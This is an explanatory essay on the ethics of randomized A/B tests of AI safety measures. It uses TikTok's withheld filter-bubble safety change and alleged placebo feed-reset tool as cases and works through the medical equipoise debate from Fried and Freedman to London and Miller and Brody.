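# Clinical equipoise and the ethics of randomized trials of AI safety measures

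## A safety change withheld from a tenth of users

A randomized trial of a safety measure randomly assigns some people to receive the measure and others to go without it. In an AI system, the measure can be any feature, filter, warning or change to the model that its makers hope will reduce harm. Doctors have run trials like this since the 1940s and have argued for about as long over when they are acceptable, since patients in the untreated group can miss out on something that works. Technology companies routinely run such trials on their users, calling them A/B tests, and usually don't ask permission.

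In August 2026 the public learned that TikTok had run an A/B test in which some users got a version of the app that the company had reason to think was less safe. Carville (2026), in *TikTok Withheld a Safety Feature From Millions*, described a confidential TikTok document for Bloomberg Businessweek. TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm in 2021 to stop it from flooding people with harmful content. The company then kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people at the time, on the old version to see whether the safer feed would make people use the app less. The test ran for up to a year, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*.

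TikTok's feed is an AI system that learns from people's behavior to predict what each of them will watch next, and picks videos accordingly. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t For You*, point out that other social networks start from the accounts a new user chooses to follow, while TikTok's feed starts from implicit signals such as how long someone lingers on a video. If sad people keep watching sad videos, the feed can learn to show them more without anyone at the company deciding that it should. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that keeps a public log of AI incidents, files the case under recommender systems in *TikTok Withholds Algorithmic Safety Feature, Exposing Millions to Harmful Content* (2026). The maker of a chatbot could run the same test by switching on a new filter for nine-tenths of conversations and leaving it off for the rest.

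### What the internal review found

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to "interrupt repetitive patterns" of videos on subjects such as extreme dieting and loneliness. The reasoning was that a long run of such videos might do harm even if a single one may not. By early 2022, Carville reports, 90% of US users had the new version. The other 10% were the control group, the people in a trial who do not get the measure under test. A control group that stays on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one is called a holdout or a "backtest", the word TikTok's staff used.

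Most of what outsiders know about this comes from a 14-page review that members of TikTok's safety and algorithm teams wrote in March 2023. Businessweek had asked the company for comment on a story about a 16-year-old user from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok doesn't normally examine individual users' viewing histories, but it did in this case. The reviewers found that the boy's account had been randomly assigned to the control group on January 25, 2022. The company's "filter bubble prevention strategies did not take effect on this user by design," they wrote. They used "filter bubble" to mean a feed that has narrowed to more and more of the same thing. They reviewed the 7,563 videos that TikTok had served him in his last two weeks and judged that 73% had sad or distressing themes but broke no platform rules. Almost 10% broke the rules.

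The reviewers also explained the decision to have a control group as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics. They recommended cutting the group to less than 1% of users, and each user's time in it from a half or full year to seven days. An update in the same document included a warning that even a group one-tenth the size had left at least 1.8 million US users without the measure.

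TikTok told Businessweek that the test was a routine check of whether safety changes were working as intended, and that the company has since refined how it runs such tests, but it did not say how. A former team leader in TikTok's trust and safety department, who worked there at the time but had not heard of the experiment, agreed that such tests are common in the industry. This person thought the test was badly designed, however, because the control group was much too large and TikTok should have left out minors and the most dangerous content.

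### Why leave it to chance?

Easier methods than a randomized trial can give the wrong answer about whether a safety measure works, and sometimes the opposite of the right one. That is the case for choosing at random who gets the protection, even though doing so may seem perverse.

Suppose an app has a button that resets a user's feed, and the company wants to know whether the button does any good. The obvious thing is to compare the people who pressed it with the people who didn't. Take 10,000 users, of whom 2,000 are stuck in a bubble of distressing videos. Without a reset, 20% of the people in the bubble will be in serious distress a month later, and 2% of everyone else. Suppose also that the button works very well and halves both figures, to 10% and 1%. (All these numbers are made up.)

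If people choose for themselves, those who are stuck have far more reason to press the button, so 1,000 of the 2,000 do, compared with only 500 of the other 8,000. The first two rows of the table show what the company would see in this case, and the last two show what it would see if it had tossed a coin for each user.

| Group | Users | Stuck in a bubble at the start | In serious distress a month later | Rate |
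|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the reset | 1,500 | 1,000 | 105 | 7.0% |
| Did not choose it | 8,500 | 1,000 | 350 | 4.1% |
| Got the reset by coin toss | 5,000 | 1,000 | 140 | 2.8% |
| Got no reset by coin toss | 5,000 | 1,000 | 280 | 5.6% |

The button halves everyone's risk of distress, but it looks harmful when people who chose to press it are compared with people who did not, because those who pressed it are in distress at a much higher rate. Being stuck in a bubble makes people more likely both to press the button and to be distressed afterward, a problem statisticians call confounding. Confounding can also make a measure look better than it is. If the parents who set time limits are mostly those who were already supervising their teenagers, a useless limit will appear to protect the teenagers.

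An analyst who knows about the bubble can correct for it by comparing stuck users only with other stuck users, which gives the correct 10% against 20%. But the analyst has to know what to correct for and have a record of it, and TikTok can see what people watch but not who has just lost a friend or stopped sleeping. Random assignment, the coin toss, avoids this problem by spreading stuck users evenly across the two groups, along with people who sleep badly, people who are closely supervised and everyone else nobody thought to count. The match is never perfect, but in groups of millions the remaining differences are tiny. The groups then differ mainly in whether they have the safety measure, so the company can attribute the difference in outcomes (whatever the trial counts or records to compare the groups) to that measure.

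Giving everyone the new version at once and comparing this month with last month would also work less well, because between months school terms start or end, the news changes, and people upload different videos.

Testing matters because safety measures don't reliably do what companies announce. TikTok built a prompt that by default reminded young users of the time after 60 minutes of use a day. When the company tested it, daily use fell from around 108.5 minutes to 107, as Michigan Public (2024) reported from a legal complaint against TikTok. That drop of about 1.4% is much smaller than anyone who had read only the announcement would have guessed. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), by researchers at Georgetown University, compares the safety measures that Meta and TikTok describe to European regulators with internal company data from American lawsuits. It reports significant gaps between the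 descriptions and how well the measures work, including for screen-time tools and reminders to take a break. A company that never tests such tools can keep offering them for years while parents rely on them.

### The "ghost" versions

Another test is also at issue. Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, sued TikTok in 2024 over what she says the app does to children. She filed an amended complaint under seal at the end of August 2026, and it became public on October 7. Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, summarized the new claims for Reuters. They concern Algo Refresh, a tool that lets users reset their feeds to escape unwanted or harmful recommendations. James alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing, though they switched it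 on and believed it was working. TikTok then allegedly compared them with users who had the real tool to see how long each group stayed on the site and how advertising revenue changed.

In the complaint, these dud versions are called "ghost" and "placebo". In medicine, a placebo is an inert pill or injection that looks just like the real one. People often feel better, or say they do, just because they know they are getting treatment. If both groups believe they may be getting the drug, that belief can't explain a difference between them.

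A dud button also provides a fair comparison group, as the table above shows. People who reach for a reset differ from people who don't, so those who pressed a working button should be compared with those who pressed a broken one. The method is quite clever, but it treats people worse than the holdout does, and worse than an ordinary drug trial, where patients normally know beforehand that they may get the placebo. Users in the holdout went without something they had never asked for, whereas users of the ghost version, if James is right, had noticed something wrong with their feed and asked for help. They then believed they had received it, which gave them less reason to try anything else, such as putting the phone down.

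James reports that a TikTok product manager for digital well-being objected in an internal chat that the tool was about openness and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that." The company could instead have offered the real button to a random subset of users and compared everyone who was offered it with everyone who was not. Most people never press such a button, so the effect would be harder to detect and the test would need more users, but no one would press a button that did nothing.

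New York's claims are only allegations so far, and TikTok has broadly denied them in court. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company confirms that its tests in general "may involve a portion of platform traffic that continued to receive the original experience." James says that TikTok made the app "less safe by design" for those users, but TikTok denies that the tests make anyone less safe.

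That denial is a little awkward, because if the old version was at least as safe as the new one, the change was not much of a safety measure. The most charitable reading is that TikTok did not know whether the change would help, and that the control group kept the version everyone had used the month before. That is a respectable position for anyone running a trial, but it would be easier to believe if the company had published the results.

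### What the test was for

The first political reaction focused more on the experiment's purpose than on the fact that it was run. On August 19, 2026, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal (2026) sent TikTok's leadership a four-page letter that called the decision to withhold the change "depraved". They granted in passing that "testing for effectiveness is common practice", but they were disturbed that TikTok seemed fixated on whether safety would reduce engagement, and that the control group included minors.

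They have a point about the outcome. A trial that counts how often people fall into filter bubbles, with and without the new version, can show whether the new version works. Users as a whole stand to gain from that answer, including, later on, the people who went without. If the trial counts daily active users instead, it shows how many active users the company loses by adopting the new version. It is hard to see how a teenager in the control group benefits from that, and if the loss turns out to be large, the company would most likely use the finding to weaken or drop the safety change.

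One experiment can test effects on both safety and usage, though, because a company that has randomly assigned people to groups can compare them on any outcome it has data for. So TikTok may be telling the truth when it says the test checked whether safety changes worked, and what its staff wrote about daily active users may also be true. It is unclear which outcome would have decided the matter if the two had conflicted. *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, a commentary on the blog Pixel Envy, asks whether TikTok would have rolled the change back if its metrics had suffered. The senators asked whether it had ever done such a thing. They set a deadline of September 1, but no reply from TikTok appears to be public.

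The blog also argues that the size of the two groups suggests TikTok already expected the change to be an improvement. A company that is unsure about a new feature usually tries it on a small group first and widens the group later, but TikTok gave this one to 90% of users and held it back from 10%. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much of an improvement TikTok expected, or whether the company had any evidence beyond a hunch. A company can be fairly sure that a change does no harm while having little idea whether it does much good.

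Other critics don't allow for that doubt. Lawyers in a wrongful death suit filed in Delaware in July 2026, which Carville quotes, wrote of A/B testing on young users that "it's like relaxing the seatbelt standards in a child's car seat" to find out whether more people will buy the seat. The comparison is strong if the withheld measure is widely known to save lives, as seatbelts are, but much weaker if the measure is like the 60-minute prompt.

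Senator Blackburn argued in an interview with Carville (2026), published in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment*, that the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill she wrote with Blumenthal, would help prevent such experiments because it would require platforms to take reasonable care against harm to minors' mental health. A Senate committee advanced the bill on August 5, the day after the Businessweek story appeared. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass in the current session.

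### What is not known

The holdout was secret, but its existence is well documented. TikTok's own staff described it, the company calls it routine, and nobody disputes that the boy's account was in it. The review remains under court seal, however, and the public knows its contents only through journalists and the parties to lawsuits.

The senators asked whether the experiment had shown that the change reduced exposure to harmful content, how many minors were in each group, and whether TikTok had assessed the risks before the experiment began. An outsider can't answer any of these questions. Accounts also differ on whether TikTok never gave the control group the new version or switched it off after they had it. The random selection on January 25, 2022, at about the time the change reached most users, is consistent with either. The difference may matter, since many people think taking away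 a protection someone already has is worse than being slow to provide it.

Nobody has shown that the withheld change would have prevented the boy's death. The OECD's log entry attributes the death directly to the withholding, but the text is machine-generated and offers no evidence beyond the press reports. The change was meant to reduce repetition. It might have reduced the number of distressing videos in his feed a great deal or hardly at all, and some of what he saw broke rules that applied to every user, with or without the change. No court has decided the question. A judge dismissed his parents' suit in 2025, after TikTok argued that a federal law shields platforms from this kind of liability, and their appeal is pending.

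The full results of the experiment would not decide it either. Among 15 million people followed for months, some will die by suicide whatever their feeds contain. With good enough records, TikTok could compare suicide rates in the control group and among everyone else. A higher rate in the control group would be strong evidence that the old version caused deaths, but it would not show which ones, because a trial measures effects on a group and cannot show what would have happened to one person with a different feed. TikTok could use the results to decide whether to end the holdout early, provided that someone was tracking the right outcome while the test was running. TikTok has also not said whether anyone was.

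Suppose TikTok had instead run a test that enrolled only adults, told them about it, and withheld the change from one user in a thousand for a week. The test would have measured how often users' feeds filled with harmful videos and stopped as soon as the new version was clearly better. The former team leader might have had no remaining complaint. The lawyers who made the car seat comparison presumably would still have objected, because some users would have gone without the protection. Medical ethicists would have asked whether informed people were genuinely uncertain that the change would help, which they call equipoise. If nobody was uncertain, it is unclear whether TikTok could have ethically run any version of the test. If some were, it is still an open question what else about the test would have had to change.

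## Clinical equipoise: from one doctor's doubt to disagreement among experts

A doctor who enters a patient in a randomized trial lets chance determine which treatment the patient gets. In an ordinary consultation, the doctor would choose whatever seemed best for that person. If the doctor already thinks one of the treatments is better, about half the patients in the trial will get a treatment their doctor would have advised against. But if doctors refuse to take part for this reason, nobody learns which treatment is better, and some doctors will go on prescribing the worse one.

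Charles Fried, a law professor at Harvard, brought the word "equipoise" into this debate in his 1974 book *Medical Experimentation*. He thought that a doctor owes each patient "unqualified fidelity" (quoted in *Equipoise*, London, 2020). *Book review* (Dove, 2017) reproduces a passage in which Fried argues that patients in a trial bear a burden whichever treatment they get, because the design of an experiment now affects their care, when only concern for their well-being should. He therefore thought it was a confusion to make the common argument that randomization is fair because everyone in the trial has the same chance of getting either treatment. Fried did not want to ban trials, but he wanted patients to know that the experiment's design affects their care and to be free to refuse.

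Fried's view implies that a doctor may assign a patient at random to one of two treatments only if the doctor has no preference between them for that patient, after weighing each benefit and harm by its probability. Suppose drug A has a 75% chance of sparing a patient 4 days of pain, and drug B has a 50% chance of sparing the same patient 6 days. Each drug spares the patient 3 days on average, so the doctor may toss a coin. If the doctor then reads something that raises the estimate for B to 55%, B spares the patient 3.3 days on average, and even that small difference means the doctor must give B.

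### Why one doctor's doubt is too fragile

Doctors are rarely that undecided, and the people who run trials even less often. Benjamin Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, called Fried's condition "theoretical equipoise" and described it as balanced on a knife's edge. To plan a trial, investigators gather evidence that makes the new treatment look like a reasonable gamble. By the time they finish, they usually have a hunch that it works, which is enough to forbid the trial under Fried's rule.

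Even if the investigators start with no hunch, the first results will give them one. Suppose a doctor knows that one of two drugs cures 60% of patients and the other 40%, but has no idea which is which. The doctor gives A to one patient, who recovers, and B to another, who does not. The probability of that result is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if A is the better drug and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if B is better. The doctor should now be 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, confident that A is better, and so may no longer choose the third patient's drug by tossing a coin. A trial would normally need around 100 patients in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably.

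One proposed solution is to have an independent committee review the results without showing them to the doctors. Freedman didn't think this solved the doctors' problem, because they have a duty to find out whatever bears on their patients' treatment. He thought agreeing not to look was like failing to call the laboratory for a patient's test results. Other writers had concluded that the duty itself must give way. One suggested that most people would happily give up a modest benefit so that others could learn something, and another wondered whether medicine needed an ethics that would justify conscripting patients. Freedman called these ideas "counsels of desperation" and doubted that enough patients, especially very sick ones, would be willing to give up a benefit for others.

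The problem was also practical. Freedman cites a breast cancer surgery trial that closed because too few patients enrolled. Its investigators attributed much of the shortfall to doctors who were not in equipoise.

London adds that Fried's rule wrongly permits trials that would teach investigators nothing new. If strong evidence already shows that two treatments are equally good, every well-read doctor will be indifferent between them, so the rule allows investigators to randomize patients until the trial ends.

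### Freedman's replacement

Freedman's solution was to look for uncertainty in the profession rather than in the individual doctor. For example, some evidence may suggest that a newer treatment, B, is better than the standard treatment, A, and convince some specialists but not others. Each camp admits that the other has supporting evidence but still thinks its own view is right overall. Even if every specialist has a preference, the profession as a whole does not know which treatment is better. Freedman called this state clinical equipoise.

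On this account, an ethical trial has to begin in clinical equipoise, and the investigators have to design it so that they can reasonably expect a successful trial to end the disagreement. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, a paper on trials that assign more patients to the better-performing treatment as results come in, expresses the second requirement by saying that equipoise must be "assailable" as well as present.

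Some investigators choose such uniform patients, and control their treatment so tightly, that the results would be no use to a doctor with ordinary patients. The design requirement rules out these trials even when experts are evenly divided. The requirement that a trial begin in equipoise rules out tests of quack remedies. Freedman's example is laetrile, a discredited cancer treatment with plenty of political support but none among expert clinicians.

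The investigators may keep preferring B during the trial, as long as they accept that colleagues they consider responsible and competent prefer A. Equipoise lasts until the evidence for B is so strong that no open-minded clinician who had seen it would still choose A.

Freedman considered a case in which an ethics committee asks the investigators whether they would want B for themselves or their families, and they say yes. He thought the trial was still clearly ethical, though many people would disagree. He argued that the standards of good medicine are collective. Doctors earn their licenses by mastering knowledge that the profession shares, and a doctor who doesn't act on a private hunch has not committed malpractice. Freedman could even quote Fried, who had written that good medicine is "the product of a professional consensus".

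I expect many patients to find this a little legalistic, because they want the treatment their doctor believes in. London has a better argument for them. When specialists disagree, whether a patient gets A or B already depends on things like who is on call and which doctors the patient's insurance covers. Stopping the trial doesn't end this lottery, but it does prevent anyone from learning from it. The argument is weaker for software, because a company usually ships one version to everybody, so there may be no lottery without a trial. Something like one does exist when some chatbots have a safety measure and their competitors don't.

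Some people who ran trials preferred to leave the decision with the individual doctor. Under their "uncertainty principle," a doctor may enroll a patient when substantially uncertain which treatment would suit that patient best. This is roughly a looser version of Fried's rule, and it is easy to use at the bedside. Supporters used it to decide who could enter large, simple trials. But a badly informed doctor is uncertain about nearly everything, so the principle would let that doctor enroll almost anyone. It would also stop a trial if half of all specialists were sure of A and the other half were sure of B, which is when a trial is most useful. Its defenders can insist that the doubt be reasonable, but then somebody has to judge that, and the obvious judges are other experts.

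Paul Miller and Charles Weijer argued in *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) for keeping both the individual doctor's equipoise and the community's. A doctor would use the first, Fried's version, to decide when to offer a patient a trial, and an ethics committee would use the second, Freedman's, to decide when to approve it. London replies that this brings back the old problem, because if each camp thought the other's treatment irresponsible, the committee could approve the trial but no doctor could enroll a patient.

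### Plotting the experts

"Disagreement among experts" covers very different situations, and some of them call for a trial much more than others. London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023), in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, sort them with a simple picture. Every expert gives a number from 0 to 100% for how confident they are that A, now the new treatment, is better than B, the standard one. An expert at 0% is sure that B is better, and one at 50% sees no reason to prefer either. Stacking the experts up along this scale makes a histogram, which can vary in three ways:

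- **Spread** is how far apart the experts are. They may all sit close to one number or be scattered over the whole scale.
- **Modality** is the number of peaks. Two peaks, one on each side of 50%, mean that the experts have split into camps.
- **Skew** is lopsidedness. For example, most experts may mildly prefer the standard treatment while a few are very keen on the new one.

London and colleagues separate two conditions that Freedman's account combined. The first, concern for welfare, forbids giving participants anything that experts know or credibly believe to be worse than another available option. This requires at least a "reasonable minority" of informed and conscientious experts to put the probability that one treatment is better than the other below 50%, and at least a reasonable minority to put it above 50%. The second, social value, requires the trial to be likely to produce information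 that improves care.

A trial can satisfy concern for welfare and still lack social value. Suppose all the experts are very close to 50% confident that one treatment is better than the other. They may have good evidence that the two are equally good, so a trial would waste money and effort. Or they may know too little to form a view, in which case laboratory work or a small early study could teach them a lot at less risk to participants. At the other extreme, the experts' confidence may be spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with each expert holding their own theory of the disease. Any single trial would then be hard to design so that it settled their disagreement.

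Disagreement between two camps of experts is a strong reason to run a trial, but it often emerges only after many doctors have started using the treatment. In the 1990s, many doctors adopted high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for advanced breast cancer before anyone had properly tested it. By that stage, a treatment's supporters are hard to persuade. When a well-run trial showed in 1970 that tolbutamide, a popular diabetes drug, was ineffective and possibly harmful, many physicians didn't accept the result.

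So London and colleagues think the best time to start a trial is earlier, when expert opinion first begins to skew. Before the melanoma drug vemurafenib arrived, most experts would probably have leaned slightly toward the standard chemotherapy, while a few expected the new approach to do far better. (The article once places this majority on the right of the scale, but by its own definitions they belong on the left.) If the enthusiasts are right, a good trial quickly wins over the mild doubters, and if they are wrong, it can stop them from persuading others. By the time opinion was evenly split, half the profession would already have taken up an untested treatment.

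### Twenty experts and a crisis banner

Imagine that a chatbot company has built a banner that shows a helpline number whenever a user's messages suggest suicidal thoughts. The banner might prompt some people to call, but it might also make others feel brushed off, so that they stop talking to anyone. The company asks 20 independent experts how confident they are that users in distress would be better off with the banner. The table gives their answers at the start and again after other companies have published two large trials. (The experts, the trials and the numbers are invented.)

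| Confidence that the banner is better | Experts at the start | Experts after two large trials |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2 | 0 |
| 42% | 12 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 6 |
| 90% | 5 | 14 |

At the start, 14 experts would leave the banner out and 6 would put it in. Whichever version users get, at least 6 experts would have recommended it, so a randomized trial satisfies concern for welfare. It can also have social value. Suppose the company follows up with consenting users, counts suicide attempts and calls for help, and enrolls enough people that nobody can dismiss a disappointing result as chance. The 12 mild doubters should then change their minds if the banner works, and the 5 enthusiasts should change theirs if it doesn't.

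After the two large trials, all 20 experts are more than 50% confident that the same version is better. A new trial would give its control group a version that none of them recommends, so it fails on welfare. It would probably also have little social value, because the experts no longer disagree about which version is better.

Suppose instead that the company measures only how many minutes a day people spend with the chatbot. The experts are as divided as they were at the start, so the trial still satisfies concern for welfare. But learning that the banner cuts daily use by two minutes wouldn't change anyone's estimate, whether it was 42% or 90%, because the experts disagree about distress. This trial has no social value in London and colleagues' sense, and the company can't fix that by finding experts who disagree more.

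### How much disagreement is enough

If one of the 20 experts in the last column had stayed at 42%, it would not be obvious whether one in 20 was a reasonable minority. London and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled how many experts must be on each side of 50%. They regard equipoise as a moral idea rather than a formula, and no vaguer than the demand for a "favorable" balance of risk and benefit. That is fair, but it leaves room for a company to go looking for one dissenter. Freedman's account suggests asking what the dissenter's view rests on. The view should count for something if the expert can point to a flaw in both published trials, but not if the expert simply dislikes banners.

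Strength of opinion also complicates the count. At the start, a clear majority of the panel is against the banner, but the average confidence that it is better is 52% because its supporters are so sure. London and colleagues also leave open whether a few people's extreme confidence should offset many people's mild doubt. The scale also doesn't show how large a benefit an expert has in mind. Of two experts at 90%, one may be nearly certain that the banner helps a little, while the other hopes for a large effect.

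The philosopher Fred Gifford has a deeper objection, which London and colleagues answer in a note. Gifford argues that choosing a treatment for one patient today takes weaker evidence than setting policy for everyone. Equipoise ends when the last doubtful expert would barely favor the new treatment for a patient, but that expert may still think it reckless to approve the drug. If the trial has to stop then, it will stop before it has produced enough evidence to set policy.

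London and colleagues reply that real experts differ more than this picture allows. Skeptics need strong evidence to be persuaded, and experts can still worry about a rare side effect once they no longer doubt the benefit. Other kinds of study can address the questions that remain. I think this reply works only when opinion is well spread out. If all 20 experts began at 50% and reasoned like the doctor with the two drugs, the first pair of patients would move every one of them to 69%, and the community's uncertainty would be as fragile as Fried's. London and colleagues could say that such a panel is not ready for a large trial, but they would then be conceding that a group's uncertainty is not always sturdier than one doctor's.

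Freedman's definition is also ambiguous. It could refer to the disagreement experts actually have, or to the disagreement they would have if they could see the trial's results so far. Most experts don't see those results, so actual disagreement could last until the end of almost any trial, even one whose investigators already knew that half the patients were getting the worse treatment. Freedman's reference to clinicians "informed of the results" suggests the second reading, which protects patients better. But that reading also ends equipoise sooner, and Freedman himself criticized Fried's rule for stopping too many trials.

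### Sixty-four trials of one drug

Surgeons used the drug aprotinin to reduce bleeding and the need for transfusions. In *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?*, Hey, London and colleagues (2017) debate the value of equipoise, and its defenders use aprotinin to show what happens when people ignore it. A review combined the results of 64 trials in order and found that the estimate of the drug's effect had settled after the first 12. The defenders conclude that attention to equipoise could have prevented the other 52, which gave thousands of patients inferior care for little scientific gain.

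This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. An investigator who hasn't added up the earlier trials can be honestly unsure whether a drug works, and under the uncertainty principle that might be enough to justify another trial. Clinical equipoise is a stricter standard because it requires disagreement among informed experts.

Earlier trials had long since shown that aprotinin reduces bleeding, but not whether it was the right drug to use. CTV News' *Anti-bleeding drug linked to higher death rate* reported that nobody had compared it head-to-head with two cheaper drugs, which cost about $150 per patient, while aprotinin cost between $1,200 and $1,500. Canadian researchers then ran that comparison in a trial known as BART. They planned to enroll 3,000 patients but stopped at 2,331 because more people were dying in the aprotinin group.

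Equipoise is therefore always about a particular comparison and particular outcomes. A company could run 50 A/B tests showing that people notice a warning label, and experts could still reasonably disagree about whether the label prevents any harm.

### Who the experts are when a company holds the evidence

Freedman could largely take the expert community for granted, since specialists in a disease read the same journals and argue at the same conferences. Researchers have since applied equipoise beyond treatments for the sick. *Does equipoise exist for masking children for COVID-19?* applies it to a protective measure, and notes that randomized studies have found many interventions ineffective that clinicians had strongly believed in. London thinks equipoise should apply to all research on people, whether or not a doctor runs it, and that the experts should come from whatever field deals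 with the hazard.

For an AI safety measure, the relevant experts probably come from several fields. A child psychiatrist knows what a run of bleak videos might do to a depressed teenager, and an engineer knows what a change to the ranking algorithm does to the feed, but neither knows both. They may also care about different outcomes. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, point out that the question of which cancer treatment is better for patients, all things considered, involves value judgments on which doctors, patients and regulators can differ. The same is true of judging a banner that prompts more calls for help but annoys a lot of people.

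The larger difficulty is that the company holds most of the evidence. Employees have seen it, but their employer has a stake in the answer and can choose whom to ask. TikTok does not seem to have consulted even its own specialists widely, since a team leader in trust and safety had never heard of the holdout. Outside experts are more independent, but they may disagree only because they haven't seen the data. If their disagreement were enough to establish equipoise, a company could maintain equipoise indefinitely by not publishing its data.

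That can't be right. Freedman's remark about laboratory results suggests that investigators can't justify a trial by their own ignorance if they could easily learn the answer. The useful test for a company is whether independent experts would still disagree after seeing what the company knows. It could find out by showing its data to a panel in confidence, before the trial and again during it. London proposes something similar for medicine, where representatives of each camp would say whether the treatment they favor is acceptable for a given patient.

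A panel like this would have its own problems. The company would probably pick the members, and outsiders couldn't check what they had seen. Products also change constantly. Heynemann and colleagues describe a similar problem in cancer research, where some trials keep adding new treatments for years and it is unclear who should confirm equipoise each time. A platform that runs A/B tests all the time would face that problem far more often, and might have to use the panel only for tests that withhold a safety measure.

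### Both conditions applied to TikTok

Whether the TikTok holdout satisfied concern for welfare depends on what informed experts would have said in 2021 about breaking up runs of distressing videos. Some might honestly have said that nobody knew whether it would help. A lonely person may find comfort in videos about loneliness, and the replacements might not be any better. London counts such shared uncertainty as equipoise too, provided that no expert can name a better option. So the holdout could have satisfied concern for welfare at the start for an ordinary adult user.

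This is much harder to believe of every user. London's test requires that, for each participant, at least a reasonable minority of experts be willing to recommend each version that the person might get. Few psychiatrists seem likely to recommend the old feed for a 16-year-old who was already watching one sad video after another. The former team leader's complaint that TikTok should have left out minors and the most dangerous content fits this part of the test well.

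The length of the holdout matters too. Heynemann and colleagues note that during a long cancer trial, standard care can improve until the control group's treatment is out of date. A holdout has this problem from its first day, because the company has already made the new version standard for everyone else. To maintain equipoise, TikTok would have needed experts to keep doubting the change for up to a year after the company had adopted it for 90% of users.

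The test's reported purpose greatly weakens the case for its social value. According to Stanciuc, the metric TikTok sought was "stickiness", and a psychiatrist could not learn from a finding about stickiness whether the new feed leaves teenagers less distressed.

TikTok's best reply might be that time on the app is itself a safety outcome. Stanciuc also describes the test as a check on whether the safer feed was less addictive, and people who use an app compulsively may benefit from using it less. But daily use could fall because users have escaped a compulsion or because the new feed bores them, and in either case they could be just as miserable as before. To find out whether the safer feed reduced harm, TikTok would also have had to measure harm, for instance by asking a sample of users how they were doing.

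TikTok may have done so. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Olivia Carville and Madlin Mekelburg, Bloomberg, 2026) quotes a company statement that it tests features to "understand how they work in the real world". But results that TikTok has not published can't change experts' minds.

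## What a company owes the people it experiments on

A manager at TikTok could accept everything Freedman wrote about equipoise and still reply that it has nothing to do with the app, because Freedman was solving a problem for doctors. Set out in steps, the reply goes like this:

1. Doctors owe their patients the best care they can give.
2. Choosing a patient's treatment at random breaches that duty unless there is equipoise.
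3. A company is not its users' doctor.
4. So a company may assign its users at random without equipoise.

The conclusion doesn't follow. A lifeguard has to rescue a drowning child because that is the job, but we can't infer that a passer-by may walk on just because he isn't a lifeguard. The argument also needs the premise that only the doctor's duty could make equipoise necessary. Most of the dispute is about this missing premise, though the stated ones are not very secure either.

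### What doctors owe their patients

London points out that Fried's "unqualified fidelity" to each patient, taken literally, would forbid a doctor from ever removing a healthy woman's kidney to save her brother. It would also rule out many trials, even with perfect equipoise between the treatments, because they include blood draws or scans that serve only the research and that experts know do not benefit the patient.

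In practice, doctors have some latitude to do things that are not for the good of the patient in front of them. The medical ethicist Robert Veatch gives examples, such as refusing antibiotics so that the drugs keep working for people who need them more. But if a doctor's duty to the patient allows such exceptions, it no longer determines how much risk the doctor may ask one person to run for the sake of others. London concludes that the doctor's role is a poor foundation for equipoise even in medicine.

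TikTok is not its users' doctor. This is less clear for a chatbot that people ask about chest pains at night, and even less clear if its maker advertises it as a therapist. A company can also take on duties through what it tells people. If New York's allegations about the "ghost" version of Algo Refresh are right, TikTok owed the users who got it a working button, even though it was not their doctor.

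### Miller and Brody's case against equipoise

The second premise implies that a doctor may randomize patients as long as there is equipoise. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody deny this in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007). They argue that a good doctor judges what is best for each patient individually. In a typical drug trial, the drug is chosen at random and the doctor doesn't know which one the patient is taking. They say a doctor would be "nothing more than a medication-dispensing machine" if that counted as good care whenever neither drug was known to be worse.

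So either randomized trials are always wrong, or the people who run them don't have a doctor's duties toward participants. Miller and Brody think some trials are plainly acceptable. They conclude that treatment and research are different activities with different ethics, and that equipoise was an attempt to hide the difference.

They also think much of equipoise's appeal comes from confusing two principles. One, which everyone accepts, is that a trial should address a question nobody can yet answer. The other is that no participant should get a treatment known to be inferior. A trial can satisfy the first without the second. When researchers test a new antidepressant against a placebo, nobody knows whether the new drug works better than the placebo, but doctors already have antidepressants that do, so the placebo group gets an inferior treatment.

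If the researchers compared the new drug with an old one instead of a placebo, they might not learn whether either drug works, because depression comes and goes and many people improve on a placebo. If both groups improved equally, either both drugs worked or neither did. Similarly, if a company compared a new crisis banner only with its old one and found no difference, it wouldn't know whether either banner had any effect.

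Miller and Brody propose replacing equipoise with the requirement that researchers not exploit participants. They accept that research has a utilitarian purpose, in that it imposes risks on a few people for the benefit of many, but they limit how researchers may pursue it. Researchers must study a valuable question with sound methods, avoid excessive risks, choose participants fairly, and get their informed consent. They may not impose even minor inconvenience to study a worthless question, and a very valuable question doesn't excuse failing the other requirements.

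Miller and Brody's view does little to help TikTok's manager. On their view, the holdout didn't need equipoise, but it did need participants' consent and a more valuable question than how much a safer feed reduces use. A company that argues it is exempt from equipoise because it isn't a doctor would still have to meet these requirements, and most A/B tests would fail them.

The standard is vague, though, and Miller and Brody admit that their account of exploitation is thin. The ethicist Lynn Jansen described trials that violate equipoise as a "bad deal" for participants. Miller and Brody reply that whether a deal is bad depends on the details of the trial and on why people join it, but they leave that analysis for later.

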